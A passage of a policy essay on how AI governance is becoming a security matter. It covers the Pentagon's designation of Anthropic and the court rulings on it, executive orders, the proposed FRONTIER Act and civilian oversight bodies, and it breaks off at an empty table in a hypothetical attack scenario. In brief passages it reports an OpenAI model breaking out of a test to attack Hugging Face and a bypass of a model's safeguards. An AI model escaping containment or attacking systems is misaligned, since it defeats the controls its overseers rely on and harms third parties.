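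In Europe, security claims about AI conflicted with lawmakers' wish to set their own rules. *The securitization of the EU's digital tech regulation* (Mügge, 2023) describes this conflict while the AI Act was still a draft. The European Commission had left military AI out of its proposal, but security arguments still entered the debate. Police forces wanted exceptions to the proposed ban on facial recognition in public places. American strategists urged Europe to join an alliance against China instead of seeking a third way between Washington and Beijing. Mügge warned that this would cost the European Union influence, because its power comes from the size of its market, which matters less when governments care most about military strength. He also thought officials were poorly placed to judge security claims about AI because they relied on the companies to tell them what it could do.

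The EU's final AI law, passed in 2024, was a compromise. It exempts AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The European Parliament had voted to ban the police from using live facial recognition in public, but in negotiations with national governments it accepted exceptions for purposes such as finding kidnapped people and preventing terrorist attacks. The police normally need permission from a judge or an independent authority each time. Counter-terrorism powers are often narrowed in this way, but here the legislature set the limits before the police had the power.

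Britain and the United States renamed their AI Safety Institutes in 2025. Both governments had announced them in November 2023, around the time of a summit at Bletchley Park, to test advanced models. In February Britain's became the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. In June the American institute, part of the Commerce Department, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that others had used national security as a guise for censorship and regulation, but he also told the center to look for security risks in AI systems, including foreign ones.

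The British government kept its institute's work on severe dangers and presented it as protection against criminals and hostile states. The American government dropped the word "safety" from its institute's name because it associated the word with regulation, and gave the institute a role in competing with other countries. Neither institute gained emergency powers, so the new names don't amount to securitization, but they do show which harms each government wanted its testers to look for. The British institute, for example, no longer handles concerns about biased software in a benefits office.

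### What the public accepts

Few experiments have tested whether security language changes what people want governments to do about AI. The closest is in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a 2019 report on American opinion. The researchers told everyone that an AI arms race with China was beginning, then gave some people one of three short articles. The first urged investment to stay ahead. The other two warned that the race could lead to a catastrophic war. One of these quoted Elon Musk, and the other quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

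Only the Musk article had a clear effect, lowering agreement with spending more on military AI by 27 percent. The nationalist article changed little, perhaps because people already knew the argument or because the introduction had mentioned the race. The appeal to common humanity had no clear effect either, although it contained the same warning as the Musk article, so the Musk article's effect may be partly due to chance or to his fame. Most respondents weakly favoured both investing in military AI and cooperating with China, and saw little conflict between the two.

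Later research on messages about AI measures worry more than policy. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with a total of 10,800 people. Headlines about catastrophe made readers worry more about catastrophe but no less about present harms, which still concerned them more. This weakens the common complaint that talk of extinction crowds out concern about other harms, at least among readers. Legislators, who have less time, may respond differently.

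Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about existential risk were the least effective at mobilizing people in every demographic group. Warnings about jobs and children were the most effective. The researchers want to build a public movement for AI regulation, so they had no obvious reason to play down the danger of extinction. People may believe that humanity's survival is at risk and still not act on that belief.

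The national claim has more support when polls don't ask people to choose between leading in AI and regulating it. In a survey of 3,488 American adults in June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that only 22 percent thought it was not too important, or not at all important, for their country to lead the world in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* likewise describes a public that agrees with the White House. But when Change Research, in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, asked voters in April 2026 to choose, most preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Republicans supported rules less than Democrats did, though more of them favoured regulation than opposed it. The race argument against regulation therefore seems to have persuaded politicians more than their voters.

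People outside the United States don't automatically think of AI in national terms either. *Governing Artificial Intelligence (2026)* reports an experiment in seven countries in which people evaluated different designs for AI regulation. On average they preferred international rules to national ones, and the preference was stronger for warfare than for workplaces or policing. The experiment varied the designs but not the arguments for them, so it doesn't show whether these preferences would hold after a government had spent months warning about an enemy.

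Rivalry seems to affect which products people trust. Zhang and Zu's *International Competition and Technological Preferences* reports a pilot study that asked 199 Americans whether the government should encourage or restrict a technology, either AI or electric vehicles. Support for an advanced technology averaged 3.5 when the owner was American and 2.6 when the owner was a rival country. The sample is small, so these numbers are rough, and wanting to restrict a Chinese chatbot is very different from wanting to put American laboratories under military secrecy.

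None of these experiments offered people the same emergency power with different justifications, so they don't show how many would grant it for the nation's sake, for humanity's, or for no special reason. *High vs. Low AGI (2025)* gives one reason to expect resistance. People who use AI for routine tasks at work may find it hard to think of it as a weapon, and this slows their acceptance of the warnings. The paper also predicts that the resistance will weaken if AI acquires plainly decisive military uses.

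Public doubts may matter less than they seem, because security agencies can classify the evidence and choose who takes part in the discussion. These agencies also have powers that predate concerns about AI. A defence department can cancel a software contract or declare a supplier a security risk whether or not voters believe there is an AI race.

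## A test in court: the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

In March 2026 the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used a power of this kind against Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. Anthropic sued in two courts. One struck down the department's action and the other upheld a very similar one, so the dispute shows in unusual detail what judges can do about a security claim.

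### Two exceptions to "all lawful uses"

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users were looser than the commercial ones and allowed offensive cyber operations, but they always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine picks and attacks targets without a human decision.

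In the autumn of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Under Secretary Emil Michael that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous attacks, and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI could do when they wrote surveillance law. He offered to help the department move to another supplier. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract, and both sides began arguing in public.

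On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would declare it a supply chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. He was threatening to treat the company as either a danger to the country or indispensable to it. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

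### The posts and the paperwork

In a social media post on the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out, and wrote that the company was endangering American lives and national security. About an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations. He directed his department to designate the company a supply chain risk, and announced that no firm doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

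Hegseth signed the formal determination afterwards, on 3 March, based on a four-page memorandum that Michael had written the day before. Anthropic received the notices on 4 March. That same morning Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract and said, "I think we are very close here."

Hegseth used two statutes, both of which let an agency exclude a supplier to protect its information technology.

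| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence authorization act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose interference counts | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add a function or otherwise "subvert" it | The same, or extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Safeguards | Written reasons, and notice to committees of Congress | Written reasons, and notice to the supplier first unless the matter is urgent |
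| Court | A federal district court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Struck down on 27 August | Upheld on 25 September |

Congress required challenges under the 2018 law to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. It filed both cases on 9 March.

### San Francisco

On 26 March Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco suspended the president's ban, Hegseth's order and the section 3252 designation. She left the department free to stop buying Claude by ordinary means. The government appealed but didn't ask for an emergency stay. Michael said the administration still regarded Anthropic as a supply chain risk, according to Fox News' *US leverages AI to target Iran's missile cities*.

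Lin made her ruling final on 27 August. She held that Section 3252 is about covert acts by an adversary, and that a company openly insisting on a contract term isn't committing one. Michael's memorandum had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during combat. The government stopped making that claim after Anthropic produced undisputed evidence that it can't access a model once the military has installed it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

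The remaining reason was that the department no longer trusted Anthropic, and much of the evidence for this was the company's public statements. The memorandum cited its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for protected speech and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. She was also not persuaded that officials feared sabotage, because they kept negotiating with the company and later discussed using Mythos, a new Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity skills. According to news reports in April, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun using it.

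These facts make a strong case for Anthropic. If the government disliked Anthropic's terms, it could have hired someone else, and Amodei had offered to make that easy. Instead, it tried to cut the company off from every federal agency and military contractor. Anthropic estimated that the measures together would cost it billions of dollars in 2026, and a loss that large would give any other supplier a reason to keep its objections private.

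### Washington

The military's best argument is that a commander who has built an AI system into an operation needs it to work. The armed forces must already obey American law, and they don't want a supplier to add its own rules and interpret them. Michael said Anthropic told officials in December 2025 that they would have to call the company for permission if they needed an exception to one of its limits. He also said an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports linked this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January.

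Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department before the designation that he had no objection to that use. A planner might still worry about the next operation. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. He objects to the uncertainty created when the military depends on a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses.

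On 8 April, three D.C. Circuit judges refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while they considered it. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they compared a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judges managing the military's supply of AI during a war, as the United States was then fighting Iran. National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* points out that the judges also conceded that the designation might violate procurement law, and they expedited the case.

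On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, reasoned that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and that these had stopped it from doing tasks for government users more than once. One such incident involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the commercial version, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem.

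The majority considered training a model to refuse certain tasks a way to "manipulate" it. It treated the company's motives as irrelevant because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news report that quotes much of the opinion, also describes the majority's view that even if Anthropic can't remotely change an installed model, it shapes each new version, and the military can't use systems that stay "trapped in amber".

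Lin had also considered new versions of the model and saw no emergency, because the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each one before installing it, and the department decides when to install it. Her answer is persuasive about urgency but less so about the underlying risk, because no test can cover every situation in which a model might refuse. Any AI supplier poses that risk, though, including one that accepts the Pentagon's terms.

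Judge Karen Henderson dissented. From the words around "manipulate" in the statute, including "sabotage" and "maliciously", she concluded that Congress meant deceptive acts of subversion, not a contractor's open enforcement of terms that the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Congress wrote "any person" in the 2018 statute where the earlier law had said "an adversary", so the majority had good reason to read the newer statute more broadly. But every software company shapes what its product does. If that counts as manipulation, the main limit on the secretary's power is his own judgement that national security requires him to use it. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in its critique *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), asks whether a logistics company that won't send staff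 into a war zone without protection would be a supply chain risk too.

### The request for a rehearing

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. It also challenges the court's treatment of notice, due process and speech. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) supports part of the petition, arguing that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a narrower threat.

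Anthropic has had far more outside support than the government. Before the September ruling, 15 groups filed briefs on its side and only Thayer filed one for the Pentagon. Anthropic's supporters included 149 former judges, retired senior officers, civil liberties groups, technology trade associations, and employees of OpenAI and Google. Lin used briefs from AI workers and trade associations as evidence that the government's actions were discouraging people from speaking. The support didn't change the result in Washington, and a court can learn little about what a statute means from the number of briefs.

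More briefs followed the petition. On 20 October, Leon Panetta, a former CIA director and defence secretary, joined former security officials and Catholic theologians in urging a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government opposed the rehearing on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026).

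Appeals courts seldom grant such requests. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks this one has a good chance because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, but the dissent and the conflict with Lin's decision also help Anthropic. The petition was still pending in late November.

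### Who could have refused

Trump and Hegseth were the securitizing actors. Their referent objects were the lives of American troops, the nation's security, and the right of elected leaders to command the armed forces. The point of no return was a deadline that Hegseth had set himself.

No audience had to approve the measures beforehand, because Congress had granted both powers years earlier. Hegseth only had to state in writing that the exclusion was necessary and that nothing milder was reasonably available. Section 3252 also requires him to tell congressional committees which milder measures he considered, but Lin found that he sent six identical letters that didn't discuss any.

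Other agencies didn't resist either. The General Services Administration and the government's personnel office began cutting off Claude on the day of Trump's post, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to use Claude the next day. Section 3252 gave Hegseth no authority over any of them. Lin found no evidence that the Federal Reserve took part, which might suggest that its independence protected it. But the National Endowment for the Arts didn't take part either, and it has no comparable protection.

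That left the judges, who could act only afterwards. They were most successful against Hegseth's ban on commerce between Anthropic and military contractors. The government conceded that no statute authorized the ban, which makes it a misfire in J. L. Austin's sense, an attempt to use authority the speaker didn't have. The ban still led law firms to warn their clients, contractors to begin reviewing their use of Claude, and more than a hundred business customers to contact Anthropic in alarm.

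### Why one designation fell and the other stood

The difference between "an adversary" and "any person" explains much of the split. The D.C. Circuit majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower definition. Another law firm's analysis, Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), adds that the majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable and read ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was involved. Lin also said she owed the government deference, but she found no evidence to defer to.

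The statutes can't explain why the judges disagreed about speech, since the same First Amendment applied in both courts. Lin examined the designation together with the posts, which are full of complaints about the company's attitude and ideology. The Washington judges reviewed only the exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain. They decided that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for its public advocacy.

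This is harder to accept because the government told Lin that Anthropic could secretly alter a future model whatever the contract allowed. She took this as a concession that signing on 27 February would not have spared the company. If she was right, the refusal to sign can't be the whole explanation.

The two courts also disagreed about the Pentagon's failure to warn Anthropic beforehand. Lin relied partly on an August D.C. Circuit decision about Hesai, a Chinese technology company that the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company. That decision required the government to give notice before such a listing unless it could show a particular need for haste. In Anthropic's case, the majority accepted that the matter was urgent and thought any mistake was harmless, because Anthropic had later sent Hegseth its objections and he rejected them on 3 June. A department may urgently need to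 start a removal that takes six months, but the notice requirement does little to restrain an official if a later appeal to him makes up for the lack of notice.

This partly fits Bright's finding that pressure ends up on the rule that institutions defend least. No one defended the contractor ban in court, and the designation based on the stricter definition fell. The one based on the looser definition survived, as did the looser approach to notice. But British ministers looked for a weaker rule after losing on a stronger one, while Hegseth invoked both statutes at once and needed to win on only one.

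The government sought a federal ban, a contractor boycott and two exclusions, and the courts have left it with one exclusion. Civilian agencies may buy from Anthropic again, and contractors may use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. For defence work, however, National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to keep treating the remaining order as binding. The precedent also covers any future supplier that wants to limit how the military uses its product.

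### Only a procurement quarrel?

A sceptic could call this a contract dispute rather than securitization. The Pentagon wanted a contract term, Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon stopped buying from it and told its other suppliers to do the same. Nobody claimed that keeping Claude on Pentagon computers threatened the survival of the United States. *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026), a post on the law professors' blog Dorf on Law, makes the related legal point that punishing a company for refusing to take part in something isn't automatically punishing its speech. But it also finds evidence in the officials' own words that Anthropic's speech had annoyed them.

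The objection is right about how the dispute began. Until late February the two sides were negotiating and their emails were polite, and even afterwards Michael seems to have thought that a contract would settle the dispute. The claim of a threat to survival is also weak, because a danger to troops in some future operation may not meet the strict 1998 standard.

But it doesn't explain the measures. The department could have ended its contract, bought from someone else, or used the normal procedure for barring a contractor, which gives the company notice and a hearing. Hegseth instead used laws meant to keep saboteurs out of military systems and claimed an urgency that let him skip the notice. Rita Floyd counts the use of existing security laws against a new kind of problem as exceptional, and this case fits that description well. Michael wrote in his memorandum that Anthropic's risk level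 had risen "from a potentially manageable technical and business negotiation to an unacceptable national security threat".

Writing for the majority in Washington, Katsas treated the dispute as a contract disagreement when he rejected the speech claim and as a national security matter when he upheld the exclusion. The two views are compatible if Anthropic became dangerous by refusing the contract term. But then the government can turn a commercial disagreement into a security threat by deciding that a term is essential, and the courts will mostly ask whether that decision was reasonable.

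Anthropic's own warnings have made this easier to argue. Amodei has written about AI-enabled totalitarianism and signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reported that a think tank aligned with Trump urged the full court on 10 November not to rehear the case, pointing to the company's statements about the threats advanced models pose to the world. If AI is that dangerous, a judge might well hesitate to overrule a defence secretary who wants tighter control over who supplies it.

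But Anthropic's warnings are about advanced AI in general, and they support limits on autonomous weapons as much as military control. They apply equally to OpenAI, which announced its own Pentagon deal as Anthropic was losing its place there.

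## Would civilian AI institutions built now hold in a crisis?

When the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, no civilian agency had the legal authority to settle the quarrel, and judges could step in only after the damage had begun. Some people who worry about advanced AI want Congress to give a civilian agency real authority now, before a crisis that might begin with a blackout or an epidemic instead of a contract. Their reasoning has five steps:

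1. A serious AI incident will bring demands for urgent action.
2. Governments under that pressure use the agencies and laws they already have.
3. A civilian regulator with legal powers, expert staff and its own information would therefore take charge of the response.
4. It would stay in charge even if the security agencies wanted to take over.
5. Power over AI would end up less concentrated than if those agencies had led from the start.

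Hardly anyone spells out the whole argument. Anton Leicht comes closest in *Locked Down*, an August 2026 essay on the politics of AI. He wants Congress to pass a basic AI law soon because laws written in a crisis, such as the Patriot Act of 2001, tend to give the executive more power. But he expects security officials to take a large role whatever institutions are built, and hopes only that civilian agencies, Congress and outside experts can keep a share of the power.

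Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, argues for deciding in advance who will respond to which dangers. He borrows from banking regulation, where the 2008 crisis showed supervisors that a danger can be noticed without anyone acting on it. In his plan, laboratories and outside researchers would report dangerous findings to a government clearinghouse. The clearinghouse would pass each report to a working group on cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, or model theft, and each group would have agreed beforehand what to do. In extreme cases, though, the groups would turn to the National Security Council, so even a plan built around civilian reporting may send the worst emergencies to the president's security advisers.

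### What Washington has built so far

In June 2026 President Trump gave an intelligence agency a central role in evaluating advanced AI models. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), requires officials to create a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects military networks, decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers may let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

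Leicht describes this as making the NSA a vital centre of power over AI, and the order's text mostly supports him. He slightly overstates the case when he writes that the government has four weeks to decide whether to release a model. The order gives officials no authority to stop a release, and it expressly rules out mandatory licensing. But he worries mainly about informal pressure. Officials who see a model first can ask for more tests or return calls late, and a company that needs the government's goodwill may decide to wait.

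The order does give work to civilian agencies. The Treasury leads a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps civilian agencies, hospitals, banks and utilities defend themselves. But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the order provided no new money and that the Treasury had not specifically requested any for the clearinghouse.

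In August, officials finished the voluntary framework for early access and showed it to companies at the White House, but did not publish it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) lists details outsiders couldn't find out, including which models the framework covers, where the thresholds lie and which partners get early access. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that officials still had not published it.

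The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, is the obvious candidate for a civilian regulator. It has tested models from leading laboratories under voluntary agreements, but it has no statutory basis. The June order doesn't mention it, although the director of its parent agency was among the officials to be consulted on the framework. According to Axios' *AI+ Government*, the center had to take down its announcement of new testing agreements while the White House was working on the order. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office then cited reports that the government had told the center to stop publishing its test results. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, according to Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026).

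Leicht is nonetheless encouraged by CAISI's "unlikely return from what seemed like a deathbed", and thinks a civilian body that is good enough at testing eventually gets invited back. That may be true, but an agency that depends on invitations is in a weak position to take charge of an emergency. Mehta adds that CAISI has no mandate to collect incident reports or enforce anything.

### What officials reach for

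AI incidents have brought calls for urgent action, but the response hasn't been in proportion to the harm. Between May and August 2026, Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing. An OpenAI model broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. On 4 October Trump created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, named after the term his administration now prefers for AI. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force commissioned a report on AI's risks at its first official meeting and discussed no new rules.

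The government had acted far more drastically in June, when nobody had publicly reported a victim. Officials believed that someone had found a way around the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's strongest model. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau sent Anthropic a directive that forced it to take Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5 offline, according to Gao (2026), *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Amazon's cloud business had reportedly alerted officials, according to the Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* Anthropic thought the problem was limited, and the government released no evidence. Fable 5 returned only after Anthropic had explained its safeguards over several rounds of negotiation.

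This episode supports the idea that governments use the tools they already have. Congress had never passed a law on withdrawing dangerous AI models, so officials used an export law. Similarly, in May 2021, criminals attacked the computers of Colonial Pipeline and cut off much of the fuel supply to the American East Coast for several days. The Transportation Security Administration had relied on voluntary guidelines for pipeline cybersecurity. Within about three weeks it issued binding requirements, under a power it had held since 2001.

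The Fable 5 directive complicates the rest of the argument, though. A civilian department issued it under a national security law and left the public unable to judge whether it was right. Whether an agency is civilian matters less than what its statute requires it to show, and to whom.

### Whether a regulator would keep the job

The attacks of September 2001 tested two civilian regulators that already had powers, staff and information. The Federal Aviation Administration set the rules for airport security, and the hijackers had passed through checkpoints it regulated. Ten weeks after the attacks, Congress gave responsibility for airport security to the new Transportation Security Administration.

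The Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept its role. Some members of Congress wanted federal guards at nuclear power plants, but the commission opposed this and in February 2002 ordered the plants' operators to tighten security. It licensed every plant, and no terrorist had attacked one. It also became more secretive and took its website offline for a time in October 2001.

This comparison of two agencies suggests, but can't establish, that blame can matter as much as legal authority. A regulator that had approved the AI model used in an attack would be in the aviation agency's position, even with a good statute. A regulator might last longer if it investigated accidents and checked companies' procedures without certifying that any model was safe.

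The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in Congress in July, would do some of this. It would establish CAISI in law and make the largest developers hire licensed private auditors, which the bill calls independent verification organizations. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, favours this design because auditors can adapt as the technology changes, whereas detailed standards written into a statute would soon be out of date.

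The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary from Representative Trahan's office, a developer could ask for a quick hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to the federal courts in Washington. Congress would receive a copy of every order. A developer that defied an order could face penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day.

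The most important clause would make this procedure the "exclusive means" by which any federal official could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates need such a clause to keep a security agency from taking over with a different power, but this one applies only when an official cites that risk. Commerce justified its June directive under export controls, and Hegseth acted against Anthropic under procurement law. An official who wanted to avoid a hearing could describe the danger as a risk of theft or an unreliable supplier. The clause would be much stronger if it named the laws that officials might use to get around it.

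None of this is in force. LegiScan's *US HB9925* showed the bill waiting in a House committee in September.

### Secrets, presidents and states

A regulator can keep all its legal powers and still lose control of an issue because it can't see the evidence. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, notes that the June order requires no unclassified report to Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. She thinks even some of a model's developers may not know how it scored, because they lack clearances. Leicht expects intelligence agencies to argue that only they have the knowledge to make decisions, and then to classify the information others would need to check that claim.

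There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. Hickok accepts that a published test would help foreign hackers work out which attacks the government can't detect. A regulator with cleared staff and a legal right to see the results, like the nuclear commission, could review them without making them public. But such a regulator starts to resemble the agencies it is supposed to balance, as the Atomic Energy Commission did.

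Civilian agencies also answer to the president. The FRONTIER Act would give its emergency power to the commerce secretary, whom he can dismiss at any time. In 2025 Trump also dismissed members of agencies with more formal independence, including both Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, and a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* names the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, as one of three vice chairs of the task force, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs.

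The states are the most entrenched civilian bodies in AI oversight because no president can dismiss their officials, and California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier AI developers. Yet the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new substantive duties on AI developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reports, according to BillTrack50's summary. States would keep their powers over consumer protection and child safety. Companies would gain a single set of rules, and a federal regulator might well have better staff than any state. But the law, which is meant to spread power, would also move some of it from the states to one federal cabinet department. Some conservatives also object, including Republican congressman Chip Roy, who called the override of state law in an earlier draft a "non-starter", according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the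 bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

### Reports and warnings that change hands

Incident reporting is among the mildest rules that safety advocates ask for, but the Cairo Review describes it as the first step in a sequence. In its account, a government starts by demanding information, then requires permission for some training runs and releases, and then draws the laboratories into classified work. It considers outright nationalization only if it finds these measures inadequate or a crisis comes.

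The sequence is a forecast, and plenty of industries have reported accidents for decades without losing their independence. But in this case it already matters who collects the reports. Stan reports that Emil Michael, a vice chair of the task force, will build the system through which laboratories warn the government about breaches, hacks and other problems. Michael is the Pentagon official whose memorandum justified the designation of Anthropic. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that the task force is also considering making reporting compulsory. Advocates could therefore get the reporting rule they wanted, but with the reports going to the Defense Department.

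Leicht prefers the model of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. The board can compel evidence but can't regulate airlines. A similar body for AI would let the government learn what went wrong without giving it leverage over the company. A president could still demand the same information through other channels, but he would find it harder to claim that only an intelligence agency could get it.

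Warnings about AI, like reports, are hard to control once they are public. The Cairo Review argues that a company that describes its own model as too dangerous for general release has "conceded the central premise behind state control". Politicians who want ordinary legislation also use urgent language. Scott Peters, a Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said that "the window to get AI policy right is closing", which is close to the point of no return in Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde's grammar of security.

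Advocates can't escape this problem by playing down dangers they believe in, but they can be specific about the remedy. A warning about engineered pathogens supports screening DNA orders, but it doesn't obviously support letting the Pentagon choose who may buy a model. Officials can use open-ended warnings about extinction or an unstoppable enemy to justify almost any power.

### Four other answers

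The main argument for letting security agencies lead is their competence. The NSA has spent decades finding flaws in software, knows what foreign hackers are doing, and has reportedly used Anthropic's Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. A new regulator would need years to learn as much. If the most likely AI disaster is a cyberattack by a hostile state, it would make little sense to put an inexperienced agency in charge. Aschenbrenner's plan for a government-run AI project takes this reasoning much further.

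But the NSA breaks into networks as well as protecting them, so it sometimes has reason to keep quiet about a flaw that a hospital would want to repair. It also knows far more about cyberattacks than about pathogens or AI systems that escape control. After the attack on Hugging Face, two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examined what had gone wrong at OpenAI. Leicht suspects that many people would have trusted an intelligence agency much less with that job.

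Others want to resist state control outright. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, which back models that anyone can download, oppose early restrictions on the models themselves. They argue that open models increase competition, help defenders and keep a few companies from dominating the market. Their position has some force, because officials cannot abuse a power they do not have. Each sudden intervention like the one against Fable 5 also gives foreign customers a reason to prefer Chinese open models.

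Anyone who downloads an open model can train its safeguards out of it. Leicht thinks no government will tolerate this once the models are dangerous enough, and he notes that opponents of the June order won only a short delay and a shorter review period. He may be underestimating those opponents, since the order rules out licensing and Gao reports that the government told companies it would leave open models out of the voluntary tests for now.

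Leicht argues that AI will come to be treated as a security matter, so people should spread power within that system. He argues that encryption software escaped government control in the 1990s because anyone could copy it, whereas AI depends on chips, data centres and enormous investment, which a state can control. He hopes for an alliance between people who fear that security officials would neglect safety and people who fear they would stifle progress. He would divide authority between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the president and Congress, and between the government and outside evaluators.

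The plan is sensible even to someone who doubts his forecast, because dividing power does little harm if the emergency never comes. But his evidence covers a few months under one administration, and he himself reports several reversals, such as the return of Fable 5. Calling the outcome inevitable may also make it more likely. Wæver wanted people to question whether an issue belongs to security at all, and someone who already accepts that it does can only negotiate the terms.

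In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, law professor Gilad Abiri argues that AI needs stronger regulation because it threatens national security. He says a country that drops its safety rules to race ahead gains little, because its rivals catch up. He cites a measure on which the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in thirteen months. He also argues that the missing rules would have stopped criminals as well as foreign governments. His remedies include liability for companies, checks on models, and screening of DNA orders.

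Abiri's argument is riskification in Corry's sense, and it gives a civilian regulator a good answer when generals complain that its rules help China. But it leaves open who should enforce the rules, so a defence department could accept the whole argument and offer to enforce them itself.

### An attack in January 2027

Suppose that at 6 a.m. on Monday 25 January 2027, electricity companies in New York and Illinois lose control of their substations. Half a million homes are left without power in freezing weather. By that night, a large AI developer in California has discovered that the attackers used agents built on one of its closed models. Nobody knows yet whether the attackers were criminals or spies. The table lists what the main bodies could lawfully do by Thursday morning, 72 hours after the attack.

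| Body | What it could do | What it could not do |
|---|---|---|
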